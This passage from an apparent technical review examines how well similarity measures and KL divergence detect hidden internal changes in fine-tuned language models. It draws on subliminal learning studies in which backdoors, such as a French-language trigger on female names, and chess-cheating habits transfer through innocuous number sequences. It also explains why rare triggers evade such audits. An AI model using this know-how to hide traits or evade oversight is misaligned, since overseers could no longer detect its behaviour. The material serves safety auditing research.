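CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance reached it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and a weighted form of CCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. The threshold is lenient for comparisons with a reference model, because a further-trained model starts from its reference, not from a different random seed. In such comparisons, a fall in similarity from 1 to 0.98 may already be meaningful.

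CCA had the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to the random seed. Its weighted form measured a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs trained from different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA handled this case much better, and when Ding and colleagues compared many layers and seeds, its distances had the highest rank correlation with differences in probe accuracy on both language tasks (0.88 and 0.91). But on the deletion test, CKA had the lowest correlation, at 0.75, compared with 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for weighted CCA.

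Another of their tests, which is closer to the question of hidden change, used 100 BERTs fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds. The models performed almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on a set of unusual ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed from the ordinary sentences alone correlated somewhat with these differences, with rank correlations of 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for weighted CCA. So internal measurements on ordinary text can carry some information about behaviour elsewhere, but they aren't dependable. On two further sets of difficult sentences, with different models, no measure's rank correlation exceeded 0.25.

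More recent evidence favours CKA in ordinary use. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) varied the system prompts of 17 language models. Models whose CKA changes reached deeper into the network also varied more in the wording of their answers, with a rank correlation of 0.76. CKA and Procrustes agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99. But changing a prompt is different from changing the weights, and a correlation across 17 models can't show whether CKA would detect one small feature in one of them.

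### Moving a few points

CKA can also fall when almost nothing has happened. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, consider a copy of a representation in which a fraction $\rho$ of the points stay where they are and all the others move a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\bar{x}_S\|^2}{\overline{\|x\|^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

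where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the points that stay, $\overline{\|x\|^2}$ is the average squared length of all the points, and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. Because CKA centres the data, moving a single point has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way. With 10,000 points, an effective dimension of 100 and an outlier that began at average length, the limit is 0.001, although 9,999 points have not moved.

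Davari and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, using the last layer before the output. They moved the representations of all images in one class in a direction that didn't cross class boundaries. CKA quickly fell towards zero, but the same linear classifier still sorted both the old and the new representations with over 90% accuracy. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but it had to move much farther. Outliers also occur naturally. Earlier work had traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant data points. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* calls a low CKA definitive evidence that the relations among inputs have fundamentally altered. That claim is too strong if a single input can produce a low CKA.

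In another experiment, they trained the classifier to reproduce its original outputs while pushing the CKA scores between its layers towards a target pattern. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, or make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. Accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 84.3% and 85.7%. In the case they examined, the network had moved its representations of a group of images from one class far away from the rest, much as in the theorem.

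High scores can also mislead. The early layers of a properly trained classifier had fairly high CKA with those of a network trained on random labels, and even with those of an untrained network, although the three networks' filters in those layers looked quite different and were not equally useful.

Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that these transformations may never arise in many applications. Later work has repeated parts of the result. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) found that CKA kept falling under perturbations that left the classes linearly separable, while an alternative measure levelled off at about 0.78. The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes language models trained to have low CKA with one another. Their representations reached low scores, but their outputs and the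 gradients of their next-token loss remained very similar. The thesis calls this a pathological solution because the training lowered CKA while hardly changing the function the models computed.

Most of the evidence on how reliable these measures are still comes from classifiers. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), the broadest benchmark, tests 24 measures on 14 architectures. It includes a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, but all its tests use models trained to classify.

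### Too few prompts

Ordinary CKA is biased upwards when a sample has few prompts relative to the layer's dimensions. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. None of them had anything in common, yet CKA rose as the number of columns grew. They give an approximation for unrelated data which, for two representations of equal width $p$ and $n$ prompts, simplifies to

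$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

For 4,096 dimensions, the chance score is 0.96 with 150 prompts, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.29 with 10,000. The formula assumes independent features of equal variance. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers the bias.

Samples of this size occur in practice. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) uses 150 prompts to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, and finds the largest change in the third-to-last layer. The pattern across layers was nearly the same with paraphrased prompts and new training seeds, with correlations of 0.99. Those checks support the ranking of the layers, but they can't remove the bias caused by the number of prompts, which makes internal change look smaller than it is.

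Two corrections exist. Debiased CKA replaces the usual estimate with an unbiased one, and in the experiments by Murphy and colleagues it stayed at about zero for random data and for real data with the rows shuffled. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a more general method that works for any score. They shuffle the inputs of one model 200 times, recompute the score each time, and treat the level that only 5% of scores exceed as the new zero. If that level is 0.80, a raw score of 0.98 becomes

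$$\frac{0.98 - 0.80}{1 - 0.80} = 0.90$$

Gröger and colleagues also warn against reporting the best match among all pairs of layers, because the highest score expected by chance rises with the number of pairs. After they calibrated for both effects, the apparent tendency of CKA between vision and language models to rise with scale largely disappeared. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85, whereas calibrated scores at fixed layers kept the original sign. A comparison with a reference model can avoid this problem by matching each layer to its obvious counterpart instead of searching for the best match.

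Nearest-neighbour scores have a much smaller chance level, $k/(n-1)$, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, whatever the width of the layer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that these scores showed weaker agreement between image and text models when the sample grew from about a thousand items to a million. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to keeping $k$ fixed, because the ten nearest neighbours among a million items are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the test depends on finer distinctions. Two such scores are comparable only if $k$ is a similar fraction of the sample.

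### The choice of inputs

Each of these scores compares two models on a particular set of inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections and found that a pair's similarity could vary considerably between collections. Scores varied most for pairs with intermediate averages and were fairly stable for pairs with very high or very low averages.

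Wu and Khosla found that RSA scores also depend on which distances are counted. Across 16 language models, RSA over all pairs of sentences from web text was about 0.53. When they gave weight only to close neighbours, the nearest 0.5% of the sample, it dropped to about 0.10. With a varied sample, RSA over all pairs mostly tests whether two models separate broad topics, such as cookery and law, and gives little evidence about whether they draw the same distinction between two nearly identical requests, which is often what matters for safety.

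To find out which properties of a sentence an RSA score reflects, they developed counterfactual RSA. Model A's table holds the distances between intact sentences, as usual. In model B's table, each entry is the distance between an intact sentence $x_i$ and an altered version of another sentence, $g(x_j)$:

$$D^{B,g}_{ij} = d\big(f_B(x_i),\, f_B(g(x_j))\big)$$

They then correlate the two tables, leaving out the entries that pair a sentence with its own altered version. If the correlation falls well below ordinary RSA, the agreement between the models depended on the property that $g$ altered. Logical changes, such as replacing "nobody is riding the bicycle" with "a person is riding the bicycle", lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who advised whom or reversing the order of two events hardly changed it. A high RSA score on such sentences is therefore weak evidence that two models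 represent roles or events in the same way.

Rare triggers are the extreme case. If none of the sampled prompts contains "cobalt-17", the trained model's response to that string has no effect on CKA, RSA or the measured KL divergence. Including it once may not help much. In a sample of 10,000 prompts with 100 equally strong features, moving one prompt's representation by its own length lowers CKA by only about 0.0001. An enormous displacement would sharply lower CKA, as the theorem on outliers shows, but a backdoor need not produce one. In RSA, one prompt among 10,000 affects only 0.02% of the distances, and ranking limits the influence of even an extreme distance.

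A sample of only triggered prompts can also hide the change. If the trigger adds the same vector to every representation, centring removes that vector and CKA is 1. The shift appears only when the sample includes prompts both with and without the trigger.

### What high and low scores justify

If debiased CKA is near 1 on a large sample, a researcher can conclude that, at the layer measured and for similar inputs, the inputs are arranged much as before along the directions of largest variation. Stronger claims require further measurements. For example, to show that a monitoring probe still works, a researcher has to run the old probe on the new activations.

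A low score means that the arrangement of these inputs has changed, or that a few of them have moved a long way. The score itself is little help in judging how much the change matters. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning and can disagree with the results of stitching, which tests whether one network's later layers can work with another's earlier ones. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), explains that two models can have different representations and still produce the same outputs, although different outputs do imply different representations at some layer unless the output layer alone accounts for the difference.

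When KL divergence and CKA are both low, a researcher can learn more by fitting a linear map from the old representations to the new ones on some prompts and testing it on others. In the stretched-feature example, the map predicts the new representation perfectly, so anything a linear probe can read after training, it could also have read before. In the example of the new small feature, the map predicts none of that feature's variation, even though CKA is 0.995.

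## Experiments that train one model to match another's outputs

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Researchers can use it to bring two models' outputs close together and then compare their representations. When the student starts from its own random weights, its outputs can match the teacher's well while its representations differ greatly. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the trained model starts as a copy of its reference. Results from experiments with a shared start are more reassuring about internals but less reassuring about hidden traits.

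### Matching probabilities or matching logits

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved that two models with nearly equal logits have final representations that are nearly linear transformations of each other, while a small KL divergence gives no useful guarantee of this in practice. They then tested whether this difference appears in networks trained in the ordinary way.

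The experiments used three datasets. One is synthetic and consists of points on spiral arms in a plane, divided into seven classes. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes. SUB contains generated images of 33 bird species, with one attribute altered in each image, such as the colour of the crest. Each dataset had five teachers, trained with different random seeds, and each teacher had five students for each of three losses. The losses were the forward KL divergence, with the teacher's distribution first, and the absolute and squared differences between the student's logits and the teacher's.

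The losses differ mainly in how heavily they penalize errors on unlikely labels. Suppose the teacher gives a label a probability of one in 10,000 and the student gives it one in 100 million. The mismatch adds only about 0.0008 nats to the KL divergence, but the label's logit is off by 9.2, which adds about 85 to the squared difference.

| Dataset | Student's loss | Accuracy | KL from teacher (nats) | Mean CCA with teacher |
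|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (teacher's accuracy 0.999) | KL | 0.999 | 0.046 | 0.580 |
| | Absolute logit difference | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.999 |
| | Squared logit difference | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 (teacher's accuracy 0.540) | KL | 0.480 | 1.29 | 0.515 |
| | Absolute logit difference | 0.492 | 1.33 | 0.767 |
| | Squared logit difference | 0.493 | 1.32 | 0.763 |
| Birds (teacher's accuracy 0.915) | KL | 0.929 | 0.645 | 0.417 |
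| | Absolute logit difference | 0.922 | 0.151 | 0.993 |
| | Squared logit difference | 0.919 | 0.173 | 0.994 |

On the synthetic data, every student was as accurate as its teacher, but only the logit students had nearly the same representation as the teacher up to a linear map. CCA ignores rotation and stretching, so neither can explain the KL students' score of 0.58. In one example, class clusters that were next to each other in the teacher were no longer neighbours in the KL student.

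With the bird images, such a difference strongly affected a probe's accuracy. Nielsen and colleagues had trained these teachers to predict the altered attribute as well as the species. A linear classifier could identify the attribute from a teacher's representation with 92% accuracy, compared with 72% to 75% for the logit students and only 5.5% for the KL students, where chance is 3%. Yet the KL students were slightly better than their teachers at naming the species.

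The size of the representation helps to explain this. Each model computes 33 species logits from only 10 numbers, so a student that matches all 33 has little freedom in how it sets those 10. A KL student has to get only the likely species right, which it can do with fewer dimensions. When Nielsen and colleagues varied the size of the students' representations, KL students reached the teacher's accuracy with three dimensions, while logit students needed six. Extra dimensions hardly made the attributes easier to read from the KL students.

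These results are weaker evidence about small KL divergences than they may seem. On two of the datasets, the logit students had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it, by a factor of 8 to 27 on the synthetic data and about 4 on the birds. On those datasets, the students with less similar representations also had less similar outputs. CIFAR-100 is a fairer comparison because all its students ended within 0.04 nats of one another, yet their CCA scores differed by 0.25. The training loss therefore affects the representation in ways not reflected in the final divergence. But the CIFAR-100 students' divergence from the teacher, about 1.3 nats on a single label, is large. Only the students trained on synthetic data had a small KL divergence from their teachers, and their representations had just two dimensions.

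Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They also warn that matching logits makes the student copy the teacher's scores for unlikely labels, even when those scores are noise.

### Separate training on the same labels

Two networks can also perform similarly without either imitating the other. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained an image classifier on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, with a two-dimensional final representation so that they could plot it. Two of the networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other between automobiles and horses. The mean CCA between the two networks' representations was 0.55.

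This shows that models that perform equally well can differ internally, but not that models with similar outputs can differ internally. The KL divergence between the two models' outputs was about 1.1 nats in either direction, so their predictions for individual images often differed even though they performed equally well on average.

A second experiment suggests that the problem may shrink as networks get wider. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to sort points in a plane by their angle into 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. Wider networks had more similar outputs and representations, and both varied less from seed to seed. However, they measured output similarity with their own distance, based on how log-probability differences vary, so the experiment does not show that a low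 KL divergence becomes safer with width. The networks were also far smaller than language models.

### When the student starts as a copy

None of these networks began as a copy of the network it was compared with, whereas a fine-tuned model begins as a copy of its reference model. This difference is the strongest reason to doubt that the distillation results apply to fine-tuning.

Research on subliminal learning gives this point some mathematical support. Cloud and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 for cases where a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from outputs unrelated to that trait. In their best-known experiment, a language model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal. The preference transferred when teacher and student shared a base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

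Their theorem explains why a shared start matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's weights after a little training. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, on whatever inputs the student will see. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by $\delta = \eta J^\top J \Delta$, and

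$$\delta^\top \Delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the same direction as the teacher did, or at worst at right angles to it. If $\Delta$ was a small gradient step on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot make the student worse at that task and will usually make it better. This holds even if the inputs are unrelated to the task. If the student and teacher start from different weights, $\Delta$ no longer describes the gap between them, and the guarantee no longer holds.

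The same algebra applies to a KL penalty, because for small changes KL divergence is approximately a weighted squared difference in outputs. The penalty pulls the trained model's weights back towards the reference's weights, rather than towards an unrelated network with the same outputs. Matching outputs therefore constrains the internals much more than it does in distillation from a random start. But if $J\Delta$ is zero on the training prompts, the penalty has no pull, however large $\Delta$ is.

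*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem is local, covering only the student's first update. As the teacher moves further from its starting point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but the student may then recover a smaller share of what the teacher learned.

### A student that learns digits from noise

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens over many training steps. It repeats another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, which uses a small network for recognising handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits using the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

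Across 100 seeds, students averaged 55% accuracy on real digits, compared with 10% for chance, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The student's training gradient was only very slightly aligned with the gradient for digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small gains accumulated.

Kitkana and Arora then removed from each update the part that would have improved digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10%, while the curves of KL divergence on the three extra outputs looked the same as before. So even with a shared start, two students can match a teacher equally well on the measured outputs when only one has learned to recognise digits. The experiment measured only three outputs, with only noise as input, and needed labelled digits to compute what to remove. Ordinary training would be unlikely to do this by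 accident, but the result shows that a shared start makes a student more likely to learn the teacher's other abilities but doesn't guarantee it.

They also added a KL penalty that kept the extra outputs near those of the untrained starting network. The penalty's weight was constant for the first of five epochs and then fell to zero. The students still reached 49%. An earlier study found that this method suppressed subliminal learning in small language models, but in this network the penalty mostly delayed the learning.

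*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on the extra outputs affects the digit outputs. The two sets have separate final weights, so training on one can affect the other only through the layers they share. In the experiments, the student learned nothing useful unless it started from the teacher's initial weights, and it learned more when there were more extra outputs to match. Random noise worked better than real images, which the paper attributes to noise exciting every direction in the shared layers.

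### How much a shared start matters in language models

Results in language models are less clear-cut. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal and trained students on number sequences from those teachers. When teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, with a median gain among those students of 35 percentage points. When the two shared only their random initial weights and had seen the pretraining data in a different order, the share was 47% and the median gain was 6 points. With different initial weights, the share was 16% to 19%, with median gains of 1 to 2 points.

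Transfer can therefore occur without shared starting weights, though it is far weaker. The comparison also shows that most of the benefit of starting from the same random weights is gone by the end of pretraining. In another model family, OLMo, sharing those random weights helped no more than sharing a pretraining corpus. A fine-tuned model and its reference start from the same pretrained weights, which is the condition with the strongest transfer.

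Tang and colleagues got a different result when they trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities. The students wrote ordinary text and minimised the reverse KL to the teacher at each token, much as in the on-policy distillation stages that some developers now use. Animal preferences then transferred about as well between different models as within one. One reason is that the teacher's probabilities include those of the animal names, even where no animal appears in the text. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding the names from the loss greatly reduced transfer within a model but did not eliminate it. The same change left almost no transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. This suggests that much of the transfer between different models depended on outputs that an auditor could have found by checking the right tokens.

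Other groups have reproduced the effect, but inconsistently. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026, *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*) reproduced it in Qwen2.5-7B and more weakly in Gemma3-4B, but found almost none in Ministral-8B. Training raised the share of Qwen students' answers that mentioned Donald Trump from 0.06% to 78%, but some animals became less popular with students trained on numbers generated by teachers that favored those animals.

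Findings also conflict on how the training method affects transfer. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer peaks at intermediate ranks and disappears when all the weights are trained. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none with plain gradient descent instead of an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. Tang and colleagues found transfer with both full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent, but in a much smaller model. The theorem permits transfer in all these cases, since it guarantees only a direction, not a size.

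### Innocuous outputs

If models with the same starting point can pass on a trait through unrelated outputs, inspecting those outputs may not be enough to detect the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Researchers disagree about what carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the teacher acts almost like a random network when it writes numbers, so only a student with the same internal structure can connect the resulting patterns to the preference. That would explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that preserved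 only each number's frequency, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia and only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So in at least some models, part of the signal is a difference in number frequencies, which a large enough sample could reveal.

Students can also pick up traits more complex than a favourite animal. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the others. In another experiment, a teacher steered to cheat at chess wrote number sequences. Students trained on them tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

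The set-up for the French backdoor favoured transfer. Dubiński and colleagues kept the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher, trained the student on the teacher's probabilities and limited the LoRA matrices to the attention layers. When they used sampled numbers alone, they reached 17% at best, and that took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. They also found that transfer failed between different base models, which fits the theorem. Training on unrelated answers from a teacher good at counting letters raised the letter-counting accuracy of a student with the same base model from 27% to 60%. It did nothing for a student with a different base model, although that student could learn the task well from direct training.

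None of this shows that such transfer happens in commercial training, but the conditions for it exist there. In GLM-5's last training stage, for example, the teacher is an earlier checkpoint of the student. A backdoor or a habit of cheating in that checkpoint could transfer to the student along with the skills the developer wants to restore, even if every training prompt and response looks harmless.

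The result of this training may also be hard to notice. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, using Qwen's default system prompt, on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student named the wolf in 50% of its answers. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%. A developer who tested it only with the empty prompt could easily have missed the preference.

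## Comparisons of models before and after alignment training

Researchers have also compared aligned language models directly with the same models before alignment training. The size of the internal change they find depends on the inputs, the training method and the measure. Because hardly any of these comparisons also report the KL divergence between the two models' outputs, they can show how much alignment training changes a model's internals, but not whether a large internal change can accompany a small output divergence. Most use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

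### Web text and instruction prompts

*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B. It computes the mutual nearest-neighbour score from each layer's activations at the last token, using ten neighbours per text.

On web text, mostly news articles, matching layers of the two models had similar neighbours at all depths. On prompts designed to test instruction following, the late layers agreed much less. Wolfram and Schein show this in a heat map but give no summary number. A developer who compared the two models only on news articles would have missed most of the change.

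This is not yet evidence that the model changed internally while its outputs stayed similar. Instruction tuning is meant to change how a model responds to instructions, so the outputs probably differed most on the same prompts where the activations did.

High agreement on web text is also less reassuring than it seems, because separately trained models agree on many neighbours too. For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours among 2,047 candidates. Two random sets of ten would share 0.05 neighbours on average. Many of the shared neighbours ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, so these layers may have grouped the texts by a superficial feature. Two models can both group texts this way and still represent a harmful request quite differently.

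### A model reading its own answers

The KL penalty uses responses that the trained model wrote, and models can represent their own text differently from other text. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-70B and its instruction-tuned version.

The difference is visible in the outputs. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, and is close to zero when the model is nearly certain. The instruction-tuned model's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. Part of this gap comes from the chat format, but the model was also more certain about its own answers than about other models' answers to the same questions. When the base model read the same answers, it was not more certain about the instruction-tuned model's answers than about the others.

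To look for an internal counterpart, G. and Lindsey chose eight quantities related to certainty, such as how surprising the latest token was and how uncertain the model was about the next one. For each quantity, they sorted the activations at layer 21 of 80 into bins from low to high and averaged each bin, which gave a curve through activation space. They compared the curves from different models using cosine similarity between matching points, which measures whether two curves run in the same direction, and CKA, which compares only their shapes, regardless of rotation.

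When the base and instruction-tuned models both read web text, the cosine similarity between their curves was between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. When the instruction-tuned model instead read its own chat answers, the cosine similarity between its curves and the base model's web-text curves was negative for all eight quantities, from −0.06 to −0.38. CKA was still at least 0.79 for six of them, but only 0.16 and 0.23 for the other two.

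This resembles the earlier worked example in which a rotation broke a probe without lowering CKA. A probe fitted to the base model's surprise curve would detect little of that quantity in the instruction-tuned model's own answers, and might get its direction wrong.

The high CKA scores are weak evidence that much structure survived. Each curve consists of a few dozen points ordered from low to high, and any two straight lines with the same spacing between points have a CKA of 1, whatever else differs between the models. The paper also reports conflicting values. The ones above come from its appendix, but its main text gives cosine similarities near zero and CKA between 0.2 and 0.5.

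The comparison also changes several things at once, including the model, the kind of text and the chat format. G. and Lindsey therefore ran a control with only the instruction-tuned model. They kept the chat format but replaced the assistant's answers with answers from a small Qwen model. The directions of the curves for the two sets of answers differed nearly as much as in the original comparison. Much of the rotation therefore depends on which model wrote the text and occurs without any change in weights. Because the control left out the base model, it doesn't show how much of this effect comes from alignment training.

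A developer comparing a CKA score with a KL figure should therefore compute both on the same text. If the KL figure comes from the trained model's own responses and the CKA score from web pages, the internal change could look much smaller than it is on those responses, where the KL penalty applies.

How much change a comparison reveals also depends on the reference checkpoint. G. and Lindsey measured entropy at each stage of training for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3. The base model was no more certain about its own text than about other models' text. After SFT it was more certain about its own text, but only when that text appeared as the assistant's answer. After DPO the effect appeared in every format, and RLVR strengthened it modestly. A comparison between the DPO and RLVR checkpoints would miss most of this change.

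### Six preference methods

Instruction-tuned models have usually been through several kinds of training, so comparing them with base models can't show which kind caused a change. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six alignment methods separately. They applied each method to three small models that already followed instructions (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B), using LoRA on the attention layers and training on versions of UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers.

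Three of the methods were PPO, GRPO and DPO. KTO learns from individual answers marked as desirable or undesirable and uses a reference model. SimPO resembles DPO but uses no reference model. ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and uses no reference model either.

Sinha and colleagues then tested how well a linear probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's final-token representation from the preferred answer's and trained the probe on these differences. The table gives its accuracy at each model's best layer.

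| Training method | Reference model | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 84.4% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| PPO | Yes, with $\beta = 0.05$ | 84.7% | 89.0% | 76.6% |
| DPO | Yes | 80.3% | 84.7% | 76.7% |
| KTO | Yes | 95.8% | 97.0% | 92.2% |
| SimPO | No | 84.6% | 89.1% | 76.6% |
| ORPO | No | 78.6% | 85.4% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | No, since $\beta = 0$ | 94.6% | 94.8% | 81.8% |

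Whether a method uses a reference model does not predict how it changes the probe's accuracy. Among the methods that use one, PPO left accuracy almost unchanged, DPO lowered it on two of the three model families, and KTO raised it on all three. Among the methods that don't, SimPO left accuracy almost unchanged, ORPO lowered it, and GRPO raised it.

DPO and SimPO are the fairest pair to compare, because Sinha and colleagues trained models with both methods on the same version of the data and with the same learning rate. DPO lowered accuracy by about four percentage points on Llama and Qwen, while SimPO changed it by at most 0.2 points. So in this pair, the method that uses a reference model changed the measured property more. But DPO doesn't directly penalise divergence from the reference model on the trained model's own responses.

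Other comparisons in the table are less well controlled. ORPO's learning rate was ten times SimPO's. Each model also seems to have been probed with answers from the version of UltraFeedback that matched its training method, which could affect the accuracies. PPO and GRPO used the same version, so the data can't explain why GRPO's accuracy on Llama is ten points higher than PPO's. No other method used KTO's version, so KTO's gains are harder to interpret.

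Probe accuracy is also an incomplete measure of internal change. Sinha and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, so the layer's representation could have rotated completely without affecting the result. The 84.7% accuracy after PPO shows that a linear probe can still decode the information, but it doesn't show whether the probe trained on the model before PPO would still work.

The behavioural scores help distinguish visible damage from less visible change. ORPO training lowered the Llama model's average score on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, from 6.33 to 2.12, so that model is easy to tell apart from its reference. DPO hardly changed the averages for Llama (6.33 to 6.45) and Qwen (7.35 to 7.39), although probe accuracy fell. KTO also left the averages nearly the same, but it raised probe accuracy by 11 and 8 points.

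Of the cases in the experiment, these come closest to internal change behind similar behaviour. But two models can get the same average score with quite different answers, so a stable benchmark score doesn't establish that the KL divergence is small. PPO's KL coefficient of 0.05 doesn't establish this either, because it sets how heavily divergence is penalized without fixing how much the model diverges.

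### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A probe can detect only a property that somebody has thought to label. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for changes they haven't specified in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Each entry, called a feature, has a fixed direction $d_f$ in activation space and an activation $z_f$, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector $b$ is constant. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it most.

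Autoencoders trained separately on two models generally learn different dictionaries, so their features can't be matched by number. Sinha and colleagues avoided this by applying the starting model's autoencoder to the trained models. In each model family, the feature that was most active on average in the starting model remained so in all the trained models, 18 in total, but ORPO weakened it in Llama and Qwen. This result is hard to assess, partly because the paper describes a dictionary of 4,096 features but numbers the tracked Llama feature 15,132.

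A crosscoder handles both models at once. It learns one dictionary in which every feature has two directions, $w_f^{\text{before}}$ for the model before training and $w_f^{\text{after}}$ for the model after it. The relative length of the two vectors shows which model uses the feature more:

$$\rho_f = \frac{\|w_f^{\text{after}}\|}{\|w_f^{\text{before}}\| + \|w_f^{\text{after}}\|}$$

A value of $\rho_f$ near 0 means the feature belongs only to the old model, and a value near 1 means it belongs only to the new one. At 0.5, both models use it equally. The angle between the feature's two vectors shows whether its direction has changed. For example, a feature for medical questions might have $\rho_f = 0.5$ and an angle of 90 degrees. The new model would represent such questions as strongly as the old one, but in a direction that a probe trained on the old model would miss.

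Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders and found that all six methods preserved most of the starting model's features. They associate DPO's lower probe accuracy with rotated features and ORPO's with weakened ones. A rotation of the whole layer can't alone explain DPO's lower accuracy, because a newly trained probe would adapt to it, so some features would have to move relative to others.

The finer categories deserve little weight. Sinha and colleagues mention earlier work showing that the pressure towards sparse activations can create features that falsely appear to belong to only one model. In 17 of their 18 comparisons, they set the threshold for calling a feature exclusive to the trained model at $\rho_f = 0.5$, so a feature only slightly stronger after training could count as new. About 95% of each crosscoder's dictionary was also inactive by the end of its training. The researchers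 did not test whether changing the identified features would change the model's behaviour.

### Following features through reinforcement learning

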